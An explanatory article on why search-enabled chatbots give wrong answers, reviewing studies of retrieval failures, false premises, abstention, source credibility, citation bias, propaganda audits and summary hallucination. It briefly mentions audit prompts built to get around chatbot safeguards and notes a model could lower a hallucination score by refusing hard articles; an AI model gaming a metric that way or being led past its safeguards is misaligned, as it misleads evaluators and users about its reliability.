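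An answer counted as correct if it matched the BBC article, but a match did not guarantee that the answer was true. The BBC wrote that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 averaged Wikipedia's figures for each season, got 4.95 million and chose "five million", which the test marked as wrong. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that a careful model could reasonably refine a rounded figure in this way. They also corrected four faulty answer keys and think a few ambiguous questions remain.

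### Why the chatbots got the news wrong

Three language models classified the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, by majority vote. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found little or nothing relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the same subject with different details. Retrieval failures therefore account for 71.5% of the errors. The chatbot found the right source but misread it in only 3.3% of cases.

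The rest had various causes. In 8.2% of cases the chatbot relied on its own reasoning instead of the evidence it had found, and in 9.2% it had the right information but gave a malformed answer. GPT-5, for instance, correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence agency belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, but had selected the Ministry of External Affairs.

This sorting is rough, since all three judges agreed on just over half of the errors. On 9.4%, each judge named a different cause, and a fixed rule determined the label. But even if none of those cases belonged to retrieval, its share of the errors would still be above 60%. The retrieval label also covers more than the search engine, because the model writes the queries and picks the sources.

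When a chatbot answers from a neighbouring source, its answer is usually supported by that source but wrong for the question. The BBC reported that the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry* cost less than C$5m (US$3.6m) per episode. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found "about $3.6 million" in another publication and chose C$3.6m. A reader who followed the link would see the same number and probably accept the answer.

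Blocking affected which sources the chatbots used. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited it in 0.2% or fewer. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that this difference depends as much on which companies obey the BBC's robots.txt file as on the quality of their search tools. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so most of the answers were probably available on other sites too.

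### The gap in Hindi

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, and Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the problem was finding Hindi pages. English Wikipedia was the site they cited most often for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi-language news outlet. This is weak evidence by itself, because the site made up only 3.1% of the citations.

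Search raised GPT-5's score by 31 points on the US and Canada questions but by only about 15 on the Hindi ones. Subtracting those gains from its scores with search leaves about 58% in English and 60% in Hindi. GPT-5 was therefore no worse on the Hindi questions without search, and the gap appeared only when it searched.

Two other things may have widened the gap. BBC Hindi covers more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots also did worse on in other languages. When Suzgun and colleagues compared education stories alone, Hindi still came last. They also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English results. The same questions asked from India might get better answers, but they did not test this.

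### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news they ask about. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions from the US and Canada set and added a sixth option, such as "insufficient information". For example, a BBC article had reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the percentage according to the Heritage Foundation instead, and a chatbot that chose 53% got no credit.

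Four chatbots took this test. They had scored 88–96% on unaltered questions. The table shows how often each one pointed out or corrected the false premise and how often it chose the right option.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did hardly better than random guessing, which would score about 17%. Claude often noticed the problem but still chose a wrong option. A user reading its full answer would at least have seen a warning, so the right-hand column understates how well Claude would do in a conversation. Grok, by contrast, chose the right option more often than it noticed the error, apparently because its searches found the real story.

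The scoring is strict, since a chatbot that answered "53%" would fail for not correcting the wrong attribution, even though the figure is correct. Suzgun and colleagues used only English questions and one method of altering them, and they describe the results as suggestive. Still, the size of the drop shows that a high score on well-formed questions is a poor guide to how a chatbot handles a mistaken one. A search based on the user's mistake tends to return pages about the wrong person or event, which can seem to confirm the mistake.

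### How finding and reading combine

A small calculation shows why retrieval can dominate the errors even when the search usually works. Let s be the share of questions for which the search finds sufficient context, meaning text that contains enough to answer the question. Let r be the share of those questions that the model then answers correctly, and g the share of the remaining questions that it gets right anyway, from memory or by guessing. Then

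accuracy = s · r + (1 − s) · g

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds sufficient context 80% of the time, the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, and 30% of its other answers are right. Accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82. Out of every 100 questions, the results are:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context found | 76 | 4 |
| Sufficient context not found | 6 | 14 |

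Retrieval causes 14 of the 18 errors, or 78%. Perfect reading would raise accuracy only to 86%, whereas perfect search would raise it to 95%. Retrieval's share of the errors falls as search improves. If the search found sufficient context 97% of the time and nothing else changed, there would be about seven errors in 100. Retrieval would cause only 30% of them, and reading would become the larger problem.

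Liu and Zhu measured something close to this split. They gave six open-weight agents the same search engine, the same collection of about 100,000 documents and 830 hard questions. For each question, people had already marked the documents that contained enough information to work out the answer. For five of the agents, 52–64% of the errors came from runs that never found any of these documents. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the share was 48%. In a follow-up with four agents on the live web, it was 68–88%, although there a language model judged whether the evidence was sufficient.

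On 366 of the questions, some agents found a key document and others did not. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. The value of g in the formula was close to zero here because the questions are so obscure that memory and guesswork hardly help. A chatbot that finds nothing has a much better chance of answering Suzgun's news questions correctly, since they offer five options.

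Since all six agents used the same search engine, differences in what they found must come mainly from their queries. On average, GLM 5.1 found 78.7% of the key documents and gpt-oss-120b found 52.0%. Searching for longer did not make up for poor queries. The weakest agent searched the most, and runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones. Agents found roughly half of their evidence in the first five searches and rarely recovered later what they had missed early on.

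*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) classified 3,273 errors that agents made when answering questions about collections of documents. In 35.7% of them the agent had the wrong document, and in 23.0% it had the right document but the wrong page. In 28.8% it had the right page but still gave a wrong answer, and in 12.6% it refused to answer. Weaker models mostly refused or retrieved the wrong document, while the errors of stronger models shifted towards misreading. The formula predicts this shift for any model that gets better at searching. Misreading was much more common than the 3.3% in the news test, probably because taking a name or figure from a short news story is easier than interpreting a page of a long document.

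### When the pages do not contain the answer

In the invented example, the model answered 14 questions in 100 wrongly because the search failed, but a failed search leads to a false answer only if the model answers anyway. If the model abstained whenever it lacked sufficient context, false answers would fall from 18 in 100 to 4. Right answers would also fall, from 82 to 76, because the model would no longer give the correct answers it had guessed or remembered without that context.

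Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what models do in this situation. They count a text as sufficient for a question if a plausible answer can be worked out from it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this by asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "404" web page error its name. A passage that explains what the error means and lists its usual causes is highly relevant but insufficient, whereas one that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient.

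Text can be sufficient without being true. The story about CERN could be a legend and the passage would still qualify, because the definition requires only that the text provide an answer. This makes the label usable in a working product, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. The text must also resolve any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

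To label text automatically, Joren and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the text and one worked example. Its labels matched those of human experts on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then used the experts' labels for these cases to see how five models responded, with these results:

| Model | Sufficient text: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient text: right / abstained / wrong |
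|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

All five models abstained far more often when the text was insufficient, but they still answered between 15% and 40% of those questions wrongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2 wrong answers out of 63 when the text was sufficient and 19 out of 52 when it was not, while GPT-4o's error rate hardly changed. With so few questions, one answer moves a rate by nearly two points, so small differences between the models are not meaningful. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

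Models were less willing to abstain when they were given text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop is desirable, because documents often supply the answer, but models also became more willing to answer when the documents didn't help. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any text and to 66.1% with insufficient text. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the 10.2% covers all the questions and the 66.1% covers only those for which the search had failed, which are probably harder. Still, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of text makes a model more confident. If so, it would encourage the guessing that accuracy-only grading rewards.

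If models abstained whenever the text was insufficient, they would withhold many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time despite insufficient text. Sometimes they recalled the answer from training, and sometimes they filled in a missing link from memory or guessed correctly between "yes" and "no".

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct with a sufficiency label from a second, smaller model. A simple statistical formula turns the two into a risk score, and the system abstains if the score is above a limit that the operator chooses. This limit could be stricter for a hospital than for a writing tool. Among the questions the system answered, the share of right answers was up to 2–10% higher, depending on the model and the questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain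 over using confidence alone was more than five points on one set when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on the hardest set, the sufficiency label did not improve the results.

Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of them. On the hardest set, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% of questions to about 2% or less, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%, apparently because the other four fifths of the examples taught it to answer.

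### Searching for answers that do not exist

Some questions can't be answered, however good the search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the unknown, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, such as whether a question about the capital of Georgia means the country or the US state. Each unanswerable question has answerable counterparts of similar length and subject, so a model can't tell them apart by style.

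Nine models answered questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool. With search, they answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5%, but they abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point. For most of the models, search helped much more than it hurt. The larger concern is that the models answered about half of the unanswerable questions whether or not they could search.

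Xie and colleagues let o4-mini run from 0 to 19 searches per question. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven, but its abstention rate on unanswerable questions kept falling as it searched more. GPT-4o mini also became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation.

The retrieved documents help to explain this. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort them into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. When every document for an unanswerable question seemed to support an answer, models abstained only 16–20% of the time. When every document indicated that there was no answer, they abstained 89–99% of the time. The questions in the two groups may differ in other ways, but the contrast is very large. People write about what is known, so few pages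 state that tigers don't lay eggs or that an energy drink doesn't give people wings. As a result, only 13–22% of the documents the searches returned indicated that there was no answer.

Instructions restored much of the lost caution. Xie and colleagues tried several remedies on six of the models, which abstained on 50.2% of the unanswerable questions when they could search:

| Remedy | Abstained when unanswerable | Right when answerable |
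|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Show it examples of abstaining | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| Have it first judge whether the question can be answered | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Add documents saying that there is no answer | 53.8% | 70.9% |

Without search, these six models had abstained about 52% of the time, so each of the three instructions more than offset the effect of search, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Adding documents did little, perhaps because they ranked too low to reach the models. Even with the best instruction, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. These questions came from existing test sets, and real users may ask a different mix. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched people's 84% of the time.

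### Which repairs have worked

When the answer does exist, searching again can help, provided the system can identify what is missing. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that checks for sufficient context before it answers. One test question asks which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer, and by how much. The first search identifies *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but not their running times. The checking model reports that the running times are missing, a second model writes a query for them, and the cycle repeats until the context is sufficient.

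On 824 questions of this kind, the system answered 90.1% correctly, even when it had to choose among four collections of documents. Google reports gains of up to 34% over a single search on tests of factual accuracy. Google was testing its own product, and the results don't separate the effect of the sufficiency check from that of searching more than once. The questions all have answers, so the results also don't show whether the system would stop searching and abstain when there was nothing to find. Xie's results with o4-mini suggest that continuing to search could do harm in that case.

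There is less evidence on better ranking. Rashtchian and Juan say that a Google reranker based on the research into sufficient context improves accuracy, but they give no figure. Better queries look at least as promising, given how much Liu and Zhu's agents differed with the same search engine. In their tests, agents that repeated nearly the same query were less likely to find a key document. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* found that after a failed search, effective agents tried something substantially different instead of rewording the query.

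All these repairs work only if the search can reach a relevant page. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested a model from the Qwen family on 252 real-life questions from online communities, many of them about subjects discussed mainly in Chinese posts and specialist forums. The model ran about seven searches for a typical question, but only 0.12% of its searches and 5.69% of its page visits found useful evidence. Searching corrected 33 of its answers but made 28 correct ones wrong.

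## Whether models can tell good sources from bad

A search can make a correct answer wrong if the model replaces what it remembers with a mistake from a page. It can also swap one error for another. In an experiment for *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou asked GPT-4o for the highest daily dose of olanzapine for adults with agitation. It answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct answer was 30 mg. They then gave it a reference page on which they had changed the figure to 45 mg, and it answered 45 mg. The second answer was grounded in the page, but it was more dangerous than the first because it exceeded the limit.

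### Memory against the page

Wu and colleagues wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a page that contained the answer. They then altered the answers on the pages, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changing names slightly (Bob Green to Rob Greene) or absurdly (Blob Lawnface). Six models answered each question from memory and then with the page. The table covers the cases where only the memory or only the page was right. In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer.

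| Model | Memory right, page wrong: copied the page / kept its answer | Page right, memory wrong: used the page / kept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% / 58.5% | 90.1% / 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% / 43.6% | 88.1% / 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% / 38.8% | 86.0% / 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% / 20.8% | 79.3% / 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% / 32.7% | 90.3% / 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% / 23.7% | 84.1% / 5.7% |

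These models, all from 2024 or earlier, rarely repeated a wrong answer from memory when the page was right. They were much worse at rejecting a wrong page. GPT-4o rejected wrong pages less often than Claude Sonnet, although GPT-4o ranked higher in general comparisons at the time.

Models repeated a page's wrong answer less often when the error was large. GPT-4o kept its answer of 20 mg when the page gave 3 mg or 300 mg. Models also followed the page less often when they were confident in their own answer. For each 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, the chance that it followed the page fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. So models are most likely to repeat small, plausible errors on matters they are unsure of, which readers are also unlikely to notice.

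How much harm this does depends on how many pages are wrong. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with a correct page. With a wrong page, it would be right only where it had a correct memory and kept it, which is 0.467 × 0.327, or about 15% of the time. If e is the share of retrieved pages with a wrong answer, then

accuracy with retrieval ≈ (1 − e) × 0.941 + e × 0.153

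This falls to 46.7%, the accuracy from memory, when e is about 0.6. By this rough estimate, even a model that is easily misled gains from search until about six pages in ten are wrong. For Claude Opus, the threshold would be about seven in ten. On most subjects the web is far more accurate than that. Search can make answers less accurate on subjects where false pages outnumber true ones, such as a fresh rumour or a propaganda campaign.

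### When pages disagree

A search usually returns several pages, some of which may contradict each other. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models handle such conflicts using contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected real web paragraphs on both sides, gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded the model's answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

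The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it. Making the text more relevant to the question raised it substantially. Unedited paragraphs that closely matched the question also tended to have higher win rates in every model except GPT-4.

The retriever has already chosen the pages for relevance, so a model that chooses between them on the same basis adds no new check. But Wan and colleagues tested only how models respond to a style of writing. They removed the web address, date and headings from each page and told the models to use only the text, so the models had no chance to recognise a good publisher.

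Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the publisher. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, so that memory could not help. They measured how the probability of an answer changed when they labelled the tables with sources:

source preference = P(answer A with source labels) − P(answer A without them)

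The sources were fictional. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned the models' sensible preference for government sources over social media. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media table twice, all 13 models switched to it from the government's version, shifting by 30 points on average. Both copies named the same account, so the second added no evidence. When two different accounts backed the claim but the table appeared only once, the shift was 6 points and the models still favored the government's version. The models evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it.

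The models had to pick an option without reasoning first, so newer systems that reason before answering may do better. But adding the option "Can't be answered" made little difference. Most models still picked one of the other answers, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

### How models respond to a citation

Text on the web often cites sources. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested how citations affect a model by attaching real or invented ones to true and false claims. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each citation gives only an author, a publication and a year, with no page to read. An automated judge, which had the correct label for each claim, marked a response as a hallucination if it got the facts wrong, which for a true claim typically means denying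 it.

The table shows how an invented citation changed the error rate, in percentage points, compared with the same kind of claim without one.

| Model | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | −13.9 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 | fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | rose slightly |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | rose slightly |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | rose slightly |
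| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | no clear change |

Khurana and colleagues describe this as deference to authority. That doesn't fit Llama, GPT and Claude well, because a model that deferred to a citation would accept a true claim more readily. These three seem to have become less likely to accept any claim with a citation, which helped when the claim was false and hurt when it was true. Some of this doubt may be justified, because half of the invented citations came from a different field from the claim, such as a medical journal cited for a sports fact. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, but those attached to general knowledge claims belonged to unrelated papers.

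An earlier, smaller test gave the opposite result for an OpenAI model. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, found that GPT-4o-mini's error rate on false claims rose from 24% to 64% when they added randomly chosen citations. The two tests used different prompts and judges, so the contrast with GPT 5.4 mini doesn't prove that newer models resist false citations better. In AuthorityBench, the prestige of the publication had almost no effect on any model, whereas a model that weighed its sources would presumably treat a leading journal differently from an obscure one.

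### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. The company sells reliability ratings for news sources and promotes its data as a safeguard for AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots choose their sources badly.

A typical audit uses ten false claims from the news. NewsGuard puts each one to every chatbot in three ways, which Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the results for ten chatbots are:

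| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard's headline comes from the first row, but the share of correct answers also rose. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that if refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Among the prompts the chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%. Even this increase may not mean they became worse at judging sources, because in 2024 they had probably declined many of the hardest questions.

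NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions on subjects they used to avoid. Search probably explains the fall in refusals, but it is a less convincing explanation for the false answers because NewsGuard didn't test the same chatbots with search switched off. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, Perplexity went from debunking every claim in 2024 to repeating 47% of them in 2025. Perplexity was already searching the web in 2024, so the introduction of search can't explain its decline.

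The choice of claims also affects the results a great deal. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-answer rate of 20% for July 2025 and 35% for August. Chatbots in general are unlikely to have changed that much in a month. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. Scores for individual chatbots are even less stable, since each is based on only 30 answers. Claude had the lowest rate in August 2025, at 10%, or three answers.

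A chatbot that writes propaganda in response to one of the malicious prompts has failed, but a bad source has not necessarily misled it. NewsGuard defends these prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test for it, but combining these results with the others makes the overall rate a poor measure of how well chatbots judge sources.

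NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, designed with NewsGuard, that used no malicious prompts. The two organizations wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

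NPR also put the questions to four search engines, a comparison that NewsGuard's audits lack. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. In 18 of 120 searches, or 15%, every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, which NPR counted as a failure. So a person who used ordinary search results would also have come across false pages.

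Some answers were muddled, falling between a debunking and a complete failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

Timing probably explains part of the gap between NPR's results and NewsGuard's. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, while NPR's stories were up to seven months old, so fact-checkers had more time to respond. Abu-Fadel also reports research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of the rest.

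### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow. By NewsGuard's count, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than people directly. Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше* cites researchers at the American Sunlight Project, who point out that the sites are awkward for people to use, which would make sense if their operators were writing for software.

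Mezha also reports NewsGuard's early 2025 finding that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a 24% failure rate for May, counting refusals to answer as failures. Researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2025 disagreed, finding that chatbots cited the network more rarely. They attributed the citations to data voids, subjects on which little else has been published.

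How often chatbots appear to cite the network depends on the prompts. NewsGuard based its prompts on claims it knew the network had spread, and a search for such a claim brings up the network's pages because they match it best. The 33% figure therefore applies to questions about the network's own stories and doesn't measure how often people come across the network in ordinary use. A test covering a wider range of subjects would find fewer citations of the network, even with the same chatbots.

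The two explanations are also compatible, because publishing thousands of copies of a claim will have the most effect where no reliable page contradicts it. Wack's research, as NPR reports it, supports this, finding that AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. NPR also found that chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. This suggests that most chatbots get the problem from search, although Claude's failed answers included such sources more often than its other answers did. None of this evidence can establish what the network's operators intended.

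The network's sites are only part of the problem, so blocking them would not be enough. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the sites in March 2025, it began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

### An update that never happened and a made-up ranking

False material can come from commercial websites as well as governments. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray, who works in search engine optimisation, describes asking Perplexity for the latest news in her field. It told her about a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's search rankings, which Google had never released. Perplexity cited two articles on marketing agencies' blogs, both of which Ray judged to be AI-generated inventions. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were still describing the update's supposed effects on search.

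Ray thinks the fictitious update first appeared in one AI-written article and that other automated sites copied it until it seemed well documented. She can't prove where it began, but her theory fits what Schuster and colleagues found about repeated text. When she questioned a model further, its answers appeared to acknowledge that the update didn't exist. The model apparently had access to the information it needed but didn't use it in its first answer.

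The second case involved only one page. A BBC journalist invented a ranking of technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, put himself first, and published it on his personal website, which had few visitors. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. Google replied that hardly anyone would search for such a thing, that data voids can lead to poor results, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in these cases.

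Google is right that the question was unusual, and one joke can't show how often models make this mistake. But the case shows that a model can accept a claim that appears on only one page if nothing contradicts it. A check for sufficient context would not have helped, because the post answered the question completely. To reject the claim, a model would have had to take into account that the only evidence was a man's praise of himself on his own website.

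### What the repairs cost

The most direct fix is to limit which sources a model can use. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to predict how the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 political claims. They scored the models on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of PolitiFact's six ratings equal weight. From memory, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately and Google's very little. When the researchers supplied summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, the best system's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

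That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the database held PolitiFact's own verdicts, which the models had to predict. It shows that models can use a good source when they have one, but a new claim has no summary yet. Someone must keep the database up to date and decide what to do when its sources conflict. Favouring reputable sites is not enough either, since a trustworthy page is little use if it doesn't address the claim. Nearly 99% of the rated sources that the search-enabled models cited were credible by NewsGuard's standards, yet the models' performance was uneven.

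A strict list of sources can also exclude the one page that would help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised for him the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. Whoever draws up the list must also make political choices. In DeVerna's study, the models' citations leaned left even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

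Telling a model to compare its sources takes little effort, but it only partly solves the problem. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess the credibility of each source and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order of preference. Caulfield says he usually gets a better answer by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again. That fits Ray's experience, but neither measured the effect. The user also has to suspect a problem before asking.

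Further training worked better than instructions alone. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. When a government source competed with an unlabelled one, the effect of repetition fell by 79%. But the model kept only about 73% of its original preference for the government source, so it became somewhat worse at telling sources apart. This result comes from one small model working with neat tables. Removing duplicate pages would be simpler, but copies on the web are often reworded and hard to recognise.

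Wu and colleagues tried using the model's confidence instead. The model answers once from memory and once with the page, and the software keeps the answer whose probability is higher relative to the usual range for answers produced the same way. The comparison is relative because models tend to be more confident whenever they have a page. For GPT-4o, this method raised accuracy on the conflicts from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model copied a wrong page over a correct memory in 10.7% of conflicts, down from 30.4%, but kept a wrong memory despite a correct page in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

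The method needs two answers to every question and access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Its benefit would also shrink if fewer pages were wrong, since half of the conflicts in this test involved a wrong page. On news questions, the model has few correct answers of its own to preserve. GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of ClashEval's news questions correctly without a page, compared with 97.1% when it had the right one.

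## When the answer says more than the sources do

A model can be given an accurate page and still give a wrong answer, because it writes new sentences instead of copying those on the page. To help show how this happens, we can use a passage that Vectara, a retrieval software company, published from a news article by someone with panic disorder. The writer says that two to three percent of Americans have the condition and that 18.1% have some kind of anxiety disorder. The writer has also learned simple ways to stop a panic attack, but calls professional guidance "a must". The left-hand column below lists invented examples of what a model might write after reading the passage.

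| Model's sentence | What the passage says | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panic disorder is more common in women. | Nothing about this | The model added a true fact from memory |
| 18.1% of Americans have panic disorder. | 18.1% is the figure for all anxiety disorders | The model merged two details |
| Simple techniques can stop a panic attack. | They work for the writer, with professional guidance | The model dropped a qualification and generalised from one person |
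| The writer recommends slow breathing. | The passage ends before describing any technique | The model read an extract and guessed the rest |

The sentence about women does no harm, because it is true. The sentence with the 18.1% figure makes panic disorder look at least six times as common as it is, and a reader who skims the article for "18.1" will find it there. A model that combines several pages has even more names and figures to mix up. Opening the full article would have been enough to avoid the mistake about breathing, but GPT-5.2-thinking couldn't open the full text of many of the research papers in HalluHard.

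### Summarising a document the model already has

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard tests for such errors by giving a model an article to summarize, so a failed search can't cause them. Vectara instructs the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and write no more than a fifth of the original length. A detector called HHEM then scores the summary against the article from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary below 0.5 as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check, which measures groundedness rather than truth. The rate excludes refusals, so a model could lower it by refusing hard articles. Vectara lists how often each model answered so that readers can spot this.

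The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and the best models' scores eventually became too close to tell apart. The new one has 7,731 articles in fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). About half are complex, such as a technical manual's explanation of which pins on a chip determine how it starts up.

When Vectara launched the new board in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest models, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Much more capable models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These models reason before they answer, and they may draw conclusions that aren't in the article, which the instructions forbid. Vectara didn't test this explanation.

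The rates look high partly because one unsupported claim can be enough to fail a whole summary. If each claim has a probability u of being unsupported, and errors are independent, then a summary with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − u)^n

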